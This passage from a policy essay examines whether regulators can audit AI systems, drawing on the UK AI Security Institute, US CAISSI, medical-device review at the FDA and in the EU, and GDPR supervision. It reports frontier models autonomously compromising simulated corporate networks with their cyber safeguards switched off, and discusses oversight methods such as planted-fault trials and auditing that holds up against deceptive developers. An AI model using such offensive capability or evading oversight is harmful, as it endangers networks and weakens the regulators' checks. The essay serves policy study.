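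The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute evaluated more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about 15 a year. Auditing that many at the depth Stein and colleagues describe would take between 58 and 536 full-time staff.

Checking a company's management and data takes much less work, about 4 to 18 person-months per model by the same estimates. An audit of the triage model would consist largely of such checks, plus the statistical tests, for which doctors must decide what priority each patient in the sample should have received. At ten minutes a record, reviewing 3,000 records would take 500 hours. A dozen people could therefore audit several triage models a year, if the regulator could hire people with the right skills, but they could not audit that many frontier models. The same legal condition would thus require modest effort from a health regulator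 but a very large effort from whoever supervises general-purpose models.

### What governments have

The UK institute is the strongest public tester. In December 2025 the UK government (2025) described its testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts the American counterpart's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the UK institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. Despite these resources, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) relays reports that several staff had gone on leave with stress from the work and received counselling.

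The American body, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stein and colleagues recorded an average salary of up to $182,000 for a deep-learning engineer in 2024. At that rate, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for about 55 engineers, with nothing left for computers, and the leading AI companies pay well above the average. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so outsiders cannot see how many models it tests or how well it tests them. The White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities, completed in August, is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

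The EU is in roughly the reverse position, with strong powers and few staff. The AI Office can ultimately order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model. The European Commission said the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that number included lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Each of the 27 member states also needs its own authorities. If each state needed only a dozen technical auditors, the EU would have to find 324. The AI Act provides for shared EU testing facilities that can advise national authorities, which seems a better use of scarce specialists than 27 small teams.

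Hiring engineers may also do little good in an agency organised around lawsuits. Stein and colleagues reproduce figures on how American agencies divide their staff between lawyers and people who monitor companies. At the Federal Aviation Administration, 93 percent are monitors. At the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law and would be an obvious candidate to supervise many AI products, 3 percent are.

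### A good audit that came too late to be a condition

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute showed that a public body can competently test the most advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a simulated computer network used to measure how well a model can attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger defences, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

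This is much better than reading the vendor's test report, because the institute built its own test and compared several models. It ran them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the models can do if someone gets past those safeguards. An official deciding whether to allow deployment would also need to know how hard the safeguards are to get past.

But the institute published its findings on 1 December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The findings could help defenders prepare, but they came too late to be a condition of the release. The institute can also test models before release, and its director, Henry de Zoete, has said that it did so with GPT-6 Astra. It could not have made OpenAI delay either release.

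Tests also become obsolete, because once the best models pass a test every time, testers can no longer use it to compare them and have to build another. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". The report on the hardest range came less than eight months after the first success on the easy one. A regulator of frontier models therefore needs people who can keep inventing tests, and a finding that it was "able to audit" could be out of date within a year.

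### Access that others control

The UK institute depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

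Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not received it. The institute could therefore no longer audit that model, even though its staff and budget had not changed.

The Trump administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode still matters for a capacity condition, because a country's inspectors could meet every skill requirement and a foreign government could still tell the developer not to cooperate.

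Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, so a developer that refused would lose sales. That threat works for a large market, but a small country that tried it might go without the model, which would also hurt its patients and businesses. Regulators don't need the developer's cooperation to get access to a model whose parameters anyone can download. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model of this kind.

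### A test the regulator can fail

A legislature that makes deployment depend on a regulator being "able to audit" needs a way to test that ability. Staff numbers are easy to count but are a poor guide to what the staff would find. A better measure is a trial audit in which an independent tester plants faults in a system and checks whether the regulator finds them.

Other inspectors have faced tests like this. America's nuclear regulator stages mock attacks on power plants to see whether the guards can stop them. In 2015 leaked results showed that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The checkpoints had staff, machines and full legal powers, so a review of their resources would probably have found little wrong.

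For the health regulator, the tester could prepare 40 versions of a triage model and plant a serious fault in 20 of them. Suppose the regulator passes if it finds at least 16 of the faulty versions and wrongly rejects no more than two of the sound ones. If its detection rate is 60 percent, it has about a 5 percent chance of finding at least 16. At 80 percent the chance is 63 percent, and at 90 percent it is 96 percent. A regulator that wrongly rejects 30 percent of sound systems would stay within the false-alarm limit about 4 percent of the time, and one that wrongly rejects 5 percent would do so about 92 percent of the time.

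So this trial would rarely pass a mediocre regulator, but it would fail a fairly good one more than a third of the time. A larger trial would reduce both errors. While the regulator waits to try again, patients go without any good models it would have approved, so the trial size and pass mark are as much policy decisions as statistical ones. The pass mark should be higher when a missed defect can do more harm.

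The trial has to resemble a real audit. The regulator should use its ordinary staff, with their usual access and deadline, and nobody should tell them which faults to expect. One of the imaginary vendors could leave a document out of its application, to test whether the auditors notice and use their power to demand it. The tester should draw the faults from real failures, such as the misleading pattern about asthmatic patients, because finding only artificial faults would show very little about the regulator's ability to audit. Since systems change, the result should expire after a year or two, and sooner for frontier models.

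The amount of work needed to test a regulator's skill is a bigger problem than the design of the test. Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent 48 hours on each model and did badly. At that pace, auditing 40 systems would take 1,920 hours, about one person's working year. If each trial audit of a frontier model took even 47 person-months, 40 of them would take more than 150 person-years. A regulator of frontier models can realistically prove its skill only on small samples or on a short list of faults for which it has automated the search, so a law that demands more proof would amount to a ban.

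Somebody also has to build the trial, and the people who can are as scarce as auditors. Countries could share a tester, though. A faulty triage model made for the Dutch regulator would work equally well for the Danish one, as long as nobody leaks what its faults are.

### Hiring private auditors

Most experts in frontier AI safety work for the companies that build the models, according to a Fortune commentary (2026) supporting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The commentary argues that independent verification should become a separate field, as financial auditing did, and that insurers could then use trusted outside assessments to price the risk of AI disasters. A government could also pay independent verifiers to audit systems instead of developing the expertise itself.

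Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose the most thorough version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious triage errors, and license private regulators to achieve them. These regulators would compete and choose their own methods, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of them. The government could take away the licence of a regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes. Private regulators could pay engineers more than a ministry can, and would gain from inventing cheaper ways to audit.

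The government would still have to measure the outcomes. It can do that for triage but not for a rare catastrophe, since several years without one would be weak evidence that a private regulator was effective. For rare catastrophes, the government would have to judge the private regulator's methods, which requires much of the expertise it was trying to get from that regulator.

A government that buys audits also needs to know how thorough they are. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a developer's claims, using methods meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. A capacity condition could specify the level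 required for each class of system. A trial with planted faults would still be necessary, because the levels grade how thorough an audit is, and even a thorough audit can miss problems.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This should create steady demand for outside auditors, which a new profession needs. But the law requires an annual audit of the developer, not an audit of each model before release, and developers now release several models a year, so a model could be released and withdrawn between two audits.

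In a June 2026 essay quoted by Coin Insider, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and called for mandatory outside audits. Auditors would test models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the authorities should block or reverse the release of those that fail. Anthropic's accompanying framework would require each large developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. To keep developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the framework proposes a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder.

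Amodei's September proposal to place outside evaluators inside the companies would ease the shortage of access more than the shortage of people. An evaluator who sits with the risk team can learn within hours what a formal request might take weeks to obtain. Chiodo's objection that such evaluators would grow too close to the staff is serious, but it does not rule out the proposal. America's nuclear regulator permanently stations its own inspectors at power plants and moves each one after at most seven years, partly to prevent this problem. AI evaluators could rotate much faster, although each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems. Who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them matter more than how often they rotate.

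### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei's comparison with airplanes does not entirely help the case. Stein and colleagues count 1,800 auditing staff at the FAA, and they found aviation to be one of the fields where public bodies are most involved. Yet the agency has long let aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because it could never do all of it alone. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

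In both accidents, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was sending it false readings. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying the system were adequate.

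The employees who acted for the FAA were paid by Boeing, which was losing orders to a new Airbus and wanted the aircraft certified quickly. In a 2016 survey of these employees, which a congressional committee later obtained, 39 percent of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

American airlines had an exceptionally safe decade under the same system of delegation. The manufacturer's experienced engineers often know more about an aircraft than any official could, and most of what they certify is routine. Delegation failed on a novel feature that changed after the agency first reviewed it, and nobody at the agency understood the feature well enough to ask for another review.

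New AI systems consist largely of novel features, and developers change them constantly, so the conditions under which delegation failed at Boeing would be normal for AI. Employees of an independent auditing firm would be freer to object than Boeing's were, but the regulator would still not understand the systems. In 2020 Congress responded to the crashes by limiting delegation. For certain critical design features, the FAA must now check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it can delegate approval. This is a small capacity condition, because the agency must be able to understand a feature before anyone else may approve it.

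### Whether a regulator that cannot audit can judge an auditor

Financial auditing is a mature profession with detailed standards, and it still needs close supervision. Stein and colleagues count fewer than 30 public staff for company accounts, but they leave out the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which employs hundreds of people to inspect auditors. Congress created the board in 2002 after Enron collapsed. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board often picks riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, a government that hands AI audits to private firms and keeps only a few administrators should not expect good work.

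In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The state regulator had to stop factories from choosing their auditors and arrange for someone to check the audits, but it did not have to become better at measuring pollution itself.

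A regulator of AI could copy most of this, and Anthropic's proposal to rate and assign evaluators is similar. The second measurement is harder to copy, because no instrument gives the true number of defects in a language model. Planted faults can substitute for that number. If an outside tester supplies systems with planted faults and a list of those faults, the regulator can score an auditor on faults that the regulator could never have found itself.

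The regulator could also send two auditors to the same system and let either of them block deployment. If each detects 60 percent of defective systems and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 16 percent, but they reject 9.75 percent of sound systems instead of 5. With the invented figures from the earlier example, the value of inspection would rise from 38.9 to 41.4 for a harm of 400, and from 16.9 to 32.6 for a harm of 1,500, before subtracting the second auditor's fee. But auditors who trained at the same companies and use the same tools will tend to miss the same defects, so the second adds little.

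A regulator that cannot audit can, within limits, judge auditors, but it still needs some expertise. Someone in the agency has to know whether the faults planted to test auditors resemble the ones that matter, and has to understand an auditor's report well enough to notice that the auditor tested a model only on adults when a hospital plans to use it on children. Someone also has to decide between auditors who disagree. This takes perhaps a handful of good people instead of hundreds, but the FAA's experience suggests that they will lose their skill if they only read other people's reports. It would be sensible for the regulator to carry out a few audits each year entirely by itself, including some of systems that a private firm has just approved.

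### Governments that prefer a weak regulator

A government can also take capacity away. CAISSI's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been running the centre as well. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. The White House planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

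Critics quoted by ABC News fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring it more attention and money. Both outcomes are possible. In September, President Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and a government that prefers self-policing has little reason to want a strong inspector.

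A weak CAISI delays no releases now, but it would block every frontier model release if a capacity condition covered those models. Developers might then press Congress to abolish the rule, but OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that some developers would rather see it funded. A president who wanted to halt AI could do so by leaving posts at the centre vacant.

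A government that wants systems approved can abuse the capacity condition just as easily, by filling the agency with friendly officials, declaring it ready and letting them sign. For patients, this may be worse than having no rule. Under the ordinary rules, everyone knows that nobody has inspected the triage model, but under a corrupted condition the hospital could show a certificate, which might also help the vendor in court when patients sue.

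A drafter can make both abuses harder. An independent tester outside the minister's control could run the trial audits and publish the scores, so that a government could not deny that a good regulator was ready or pretend that a bad one was. The regulator could also publish its findings, withholding only details that would help attackers. Fees on the companies it inspects could provide part of its funding, as Stein and colleagues suggest, with the amounts fixed in law. But an agency that depends on fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. A legislature could still repeal the rule, but it would have to do so by a public vote.

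## Medical devices: approving software that reviewers cannot fully explain

American and European law already require someone other than the maker to review most risky medical devices before they can be sold. Many of those devices now contain opaque models. Reviewers approve them because the law requires a device to work well enough for its stated purpose but doesn't require anyone to explain why it gave a particular answer.

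The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 devices on its public list of AI products in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before (Mesko, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). About three quarters of those authorised by the end of 2025 are radiology devices (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). The true total is probably higher, because the FDA compiles the list by searching its published summaries for AI-related terms.

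### How a device gets permission in the United States

Software can be a medical device on its own if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat patients. The intended use also largely determines its risk class. Class I covers simple devices such as bandages, most of which need no review. Most AI software is in class II, for moderate risk. Class III covers devices whose failure can kill, such as pacemakers. These need full premarket approval, usually backed by clinical trials.

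The usual route for class II devices is the 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The maker argues that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. About 97 percent of AI devices have come through this route.

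A new kind of device has no predicate, so it falls into class III by default even if it is fairly harmless. Its maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to move the device to a lower class and write requirements for that type. In February 2018 the FDA granted one for Viz.ai's software, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. The company had compared the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 scans and shown that specialists could get the alert sooner. Makers of similar software could then use Viz.ai's as a predicate.

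For software of this type, the FDA requires a description of the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and its known limits, but the maker doesn't have to explain why the network flagged one scan and not another. Reviewers normally work from the maker's test results and don't run the model themselves. This is closer to reviewing an experiment than to the white-box audits that Casper and colleagues want.

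Comparison with a predicate has its own weakness, because small losses in accuracy can add up. Suppose a new device can pass while missing one more case in a hundred than its predicate. After five generations, a device could miss five more cases in a hundred than the first one did, even though each reviewer approved only a small difference.

American law gives explanation one role, which is to exempt some products from review. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises doctors is not a device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The vendor of our triage model couldn't use this exemption, because no doctor can see why the model puts one patient ahead of another. The vendor would need a predicate or a De Novo request.

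Some opaque software has reached patients without FDA review. Hundreds of American hospitals used one such model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, which supplies the hospitals' record systems. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis.

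### An insulin app goes through review

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. A doctor enters a treatment plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by speaking or typing, and the software calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

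The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) found the new product substantially equivalent to d-Nav. UpDoc's summary, published with the letter, lists the voice and chat interface among the key differences. Both products are in class II under a regulation written for "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators", which also covers drug-dose calculators. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the application as received on 29 September 2025 and decided on 23 December, 85 days later.

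The reviewers saw the software's specifications, test results, risk analysis and security measures, as well as studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous mistakes. The "Clinical Studies" section of the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reads only "Not applicable". That entry is defensible for the app's arithmetic, because an inspector can check a fixed formula exhaustively and doctors set its limits.

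The conversational part of the app is less reassuring. UpDoc bills the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, argues that the main danger is that the language model passes the wrong facts to the calculator. If a patient says "one forty" and the model records 240, the formula will correctly compute a dose for the wrong blood sugar. The FDA's public file gives no error rate for this step. A randomised trial at Stanford had earlier tested a voice-based system for managing insulin, but Innolitics notes that the FDA's file doesn't identify the language model in the cleared product or its version.

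### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a hip implant better than a model whose developer wants to retrain it every few months. Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

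UpDoc's plan lets the company add Spanish or Mandarin, accept readings from new glucose monitors and support new kinds of insulin. The company may also update the highest dose a doctor can configure. Every automated test must pass, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. If the company departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety and doesn't file a new application, it breaks the law.

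A plan for the triage model would need more statistics. It might let the vendor retrain on each new year of admissions as long as the new version missed no more heart attacks than the original, overall and among women. Extending the model to children would require a new review. Each version should be compared with the original, since small permitted losses could otherwise accumulate across updates. The vendor would also need fresh test records, because Cen and Alur's warning about reusing the same data applies to every retrained version it tries.

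Approving a plan for updates in advance largely answers the worry that a hospital would wait months for a routine fix. This works because reviewers can say beforehand what a good update looks like. About a tenth of new AI clearances in 2025 included such a plan, according to IntuitionLabs, so most makers either do not plan significant changes or expect to file again.

### Devices built on language models

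Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had not. Mesko likewise counts none with a large language model. UpDoc's claim contradicts both, unless the FDA doesn't count software whose language model only collects information. Innolitics also thought the company might have announced a newer product than the one cleared in December. Nothing in the public record suggests that the FDA has cleared a language model to make the clinical decision itself.

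On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might review such devices. A device that accepts free text can receive more kinds of input than anyone could test. The agency is therefore considering a "competency-based" review, which would include benchmark tests before sale and is inspired by how the medical profession examines and supervises doctors. This approach resembles the surgeon's licence that Konrad and colleagues use as their model. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

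Many device makers build on another company's language model and know little about how it works. In the paper, the FDA also suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which reviewers could consult whenever a device used that model. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a capsule maker telling the FDA its recipe without telling the drug company. Filing would save reviewers from asking every device maker for facts it doesn't have. But a developer that earns little from medicine may not bother to file, and the proposal gives reviewers no way to compel it.

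None of this is policy yet. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper, which contains 26 questions for the public, is not even draft guidance. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the paper has received more than 500 comments.

Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA can choose not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorisation while a maker collects data from patients' use of its device. The agency expects to accept about ten makers in each of four areas, such as diabetes and depression. The devices must accompany clinician-supervised treatment and must not pose a potential for serious risk. Makers propose performance goals and a schedule for reporting problems, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

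Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that two of the companies taking part, Limbic and Cadence Solutions, use generative AI. Limbic's voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, and Cadence's tool helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs.

A capacity condition would keep both products away from patients until the FDA knew how to review them. The pilot instead uses limited deployment to learn how, which is the best answer to the objection that a ban produces no data. But its safeguards depend on the FDA judging which products are low-risk, which is hard for a new kind of therapy. The agency may also waive rules on informed consent and ethics boards, so some patients may not learn they are helping to test a product.

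### How good the evidence is

A 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues is the source of the finding, cited by Konrad and colleagues, that only 9.0 percent of device documents included a prospective study for surveillance after sale. Muralidharan's team read the FDA's public documents for the 692 devices, authorised between 1995 and 2023, and looked for the information an outsider would need to judge safety and fairness. Only 46.1 percent of the documents gave detailed results of performance studies, 81.6 percent did not mention the patients' ages, and only 3.6 percent reported race or ethnicity.

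These numbers cover only what the public can see. The FDA's reviewers also have the confidential application, which may contain much more, and a document written before a device goes on sale can contain at most a plan for monitoring it later. The numbers therefore don't show that the other 91 percent go unmonitored. But a hospital still can't look up whether a device worked well on patients over 80, and neither can a researcher who wants to check the FDA's work.

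Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial. Three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

Lunde's search may have missed some research. It found peer-reviewed publications for 12 devices, whereas *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found published results for 39.4 percent of devices cleared up to July 2023, though the two probably counted different things. Many devices, such as a program that measures the volume of the heart and shows its outline to a radiologist, don't need a trial with deaths as the outcome. A triage model does need something like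 one, because it could rank patients accurately and still leave them no better off if doctors ignored the ranking.

The benefit-risk study found that 5.2 percent of the devices had reported adverse events and that makers had recalled 5.8 percent. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared through 510(k). The adverse event rate can miss harm, though, because an event enters the FDA's database only if somebody connects the harm to the device. When software fails to flag a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and a patient who learns of the tumour two years later has no reason to suspect the software.

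*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined that database for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Many entries were missing, vague or wrong, and the most important risks, such as training data that did not resemble the patients, did not appear. A low rate of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that FDA reviewers catch most defects. Nobody has measured their detection rate with planted faults, so the FDA, the most experienced regulator of AI products, could not say whether it would pass the trial described earlier for a health regulator.

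### When reviewers lose their jobs

A maker can't sell a class II device until the FDA clears it, so if the agency doesn't decide, the device stays off the market, as it would after a refusal. Makers pay fees that fund part of the reviewing, and in return the agency commits to targets for how fast it decides. The Trump administration abruptly tested this arrangement in February 2025, when it dismissed recently hired staff across the government. Roughly 200 of them worked at the FDA's device centre, including reviewers and specialists in AI.

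The device industry's trade association, AdvaMed, objected, and within about a week the agency was asking many of them to come back. This supports the argument that companies will defend a regulator's budget when they can't sell without its approval. But companies want decisions, and a quick approval by a tired reviewer would serve them just as well as a careful one.

In April 2025 the health department cut about 3,500 more jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would spare reviewers of drugs and devices, but they removed many people who supported the reviewers' work. The FDA continued to authorise devices. UpDoc got its decision in under three months that autumn, and the agency's list of AI devices had grown by 163 by the following September. In June 2025 the FDA also gave its staff a generative AI assistant, Elsa, for tasks such as summarising reports of adverse events.

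The steady flow of clearances is weak evidence of their quality. An agency with fewer people can meet its deadlines by examining each file less closely, and its published review times would stay the same. A statute that made deployment depend on the regulator's capacity would also fail to detect less careful review if it measured capacity by the number of decisions.

### Europe's shortage of assessors

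The European Union leaves device assessment to notified bodies, which manufacturers choose and pay. The system's worst failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

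The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. TÜV Rheinland could have come unannounced, examined the implants or compared the company's purchases of gel with its production. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body did not have to do any of this unless it had evidence that a device might not comply. Although TÜV Rheinland had the mandate, the powers and trained staff, a trial audit could have exposed its weakness, but only if one of the imaginary manufacturers in the trial was lying.

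The scandal helped produce the Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies must now make at least one unannounced visit to each maker every five years. Every notified body had to requalify under stricter rules, and every device already on sale eventually needed a new certificate. The regulation also moved much medical software out of the lowest risk class, where makers had declared their own products compliant. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment now generally needs a notified body's approval, and our triage model would too.

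The EU had thus raised the standard for assessors while greatly increasing their work. About 20 bodies had qualified when the regulation took effect, compared with around 80 under the old rules a decade earlier. By October 2022, makers had filed about 8,120 applications, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024. At their existing pace, the bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by May 2024.

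Getting a certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. Notified bodies complained that makers applied late and sent incomplete files, while makers complained that assessments were slow and unpredictable. In a 2022 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, about half of the companies planned to withdraw some products. Companies had an interest in making the problem sound serious, but doctors were worried too. Children's heart specialists warned that they were losing access to balloon catheters for newborns, which sell in such small numbers that a new certificate may cost more than they earn.

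This is the closest that any large market has come to a capacity condition in practice. A device could be safe and still become illegal to sell because nobody qualified had time to assess it. To avoid that, the EU passed a regulation in March 2023 that extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

The extension was better designed than the later delay of the AI Act. It covered devices that had already met the old rules, and makers had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by September 2024. They also lost the extension if they significantly changed the device's design or purpose. Patients therefore kept access to products with a track record, and makers could not put off applying. But the limit on changes discouraged improvements, and the extension did not help makers of new products, so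 a hospital could keep buying an old scoring program while a better triage model was still awaiting certification.

More bodies have qualified since, bringing the total to just over 50 by late 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader reform. It would end the five-year limit on certificates, put some software in lower risk classes and let manufacturers have planned changes approved in advance, much as the FDA does. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. Some of these changes would sensibly save assessors' time on familiar products. Putting software in lower risk classes is a cruder way to shorten the queue, because fewer products would need outside approval.

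### What carries over to other kinds of AI

Regulators can review medical devices that use opaque models because each device, like the triage model, has a stated purpose and doctors usually learn whether it was right. Medicine also had a long tradition of trials before AI. Regulators could use most of the same method for AI systems with similarly narrow jobs, such as reading meters or inspecting welds, without asking for an explanation of the model.

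Hiring and lending models are harder to audit, even though their purposes are narrow. A hospital eventually treats the patients whom the triage model placed last, so it sees what happened to them. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, so a model that wrongly rejects good applicants from one neighbourhood could look accurate in the bank's records indefinitely. An auditor of a credit model would need other evidence, such as how rejected applicants fared with a different lender.

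The method fails at its first step for general-purpose models, because it depends on what the maker says the product is for. UpDoc needed clearance because the company sells its app for managing insulin. Ordinary chatbots are outside the FDA's authority as long as their makers don't market them for treatment, whatever people use them for. A person with diabetes can ask one how much insulin to take, and no doctor will have set a maximum dose. MedTech Dive reports that nearly a quarter of users in one survey said they had used a language model for mental health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University quoted there, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

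## Data protection: supervisors with the power to stop a system

A European data protection authority can stop a general-purpose chatbot outside the FDA's jurisdiction, because the GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles data about people in the EU, whatever its product is for. In 2023 Italy's authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for four weeks without examining the model.

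### From impact assessment to ban

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must write an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes what the organisation will do with the data, why that is necessary, what could go wrong and what safeguards will help. Article 35 lists large-scale use of health data as one such case, so a hospital would need an assessment before it ran patients' records through our triage model. The duty falls on the hospital because it decides what the data are for, even though the vendor knows far more about the model.

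Article 36 requires prior consultation, which means an organisation must consult the authority before it starts if safeguards can't deal with the risks it has identified, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Prior Consultation*. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, according to the text in Convert's *Article 36 GDPR Prior consultation*. It can take six more weeks over a complex case and pause the deadline while it waits for information.

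If the authority does not respond by the deadline, the hospital may switch the model on. The authority's silence counts as neither approval nor refusal, and under the GDPR's preamble it keeps all its powers, including the power to ban the processing later. For patients, the effect is much like approval because the model starts ranking them, but without an actual approval the hospital has no assurance that it may keep using the model.

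Member states can set stricter rules for tasks in the public interest, including public health, by requiring the data protection authority's permission in advance. A country could therefore require public hospitals to get a permit before using triage models, without any change to EU law.

Organisations have seldom used prior consultation. Osiej and Czarnecki (2020), in *The requests for prior consultation*, asked national authorities how many requests they had received since the GDPR took effect in 2018. Finland reported 90, Croatia 35, Sweden 30, the United Kingdom 10 and Germany one. In Poland, the first request failed on formalities, including a faulty power of attorney, and the authority had not yet given any advice. These counts predate ChatGPT, but they cover more than two years in which companies and governments adopted a lot of risky software.

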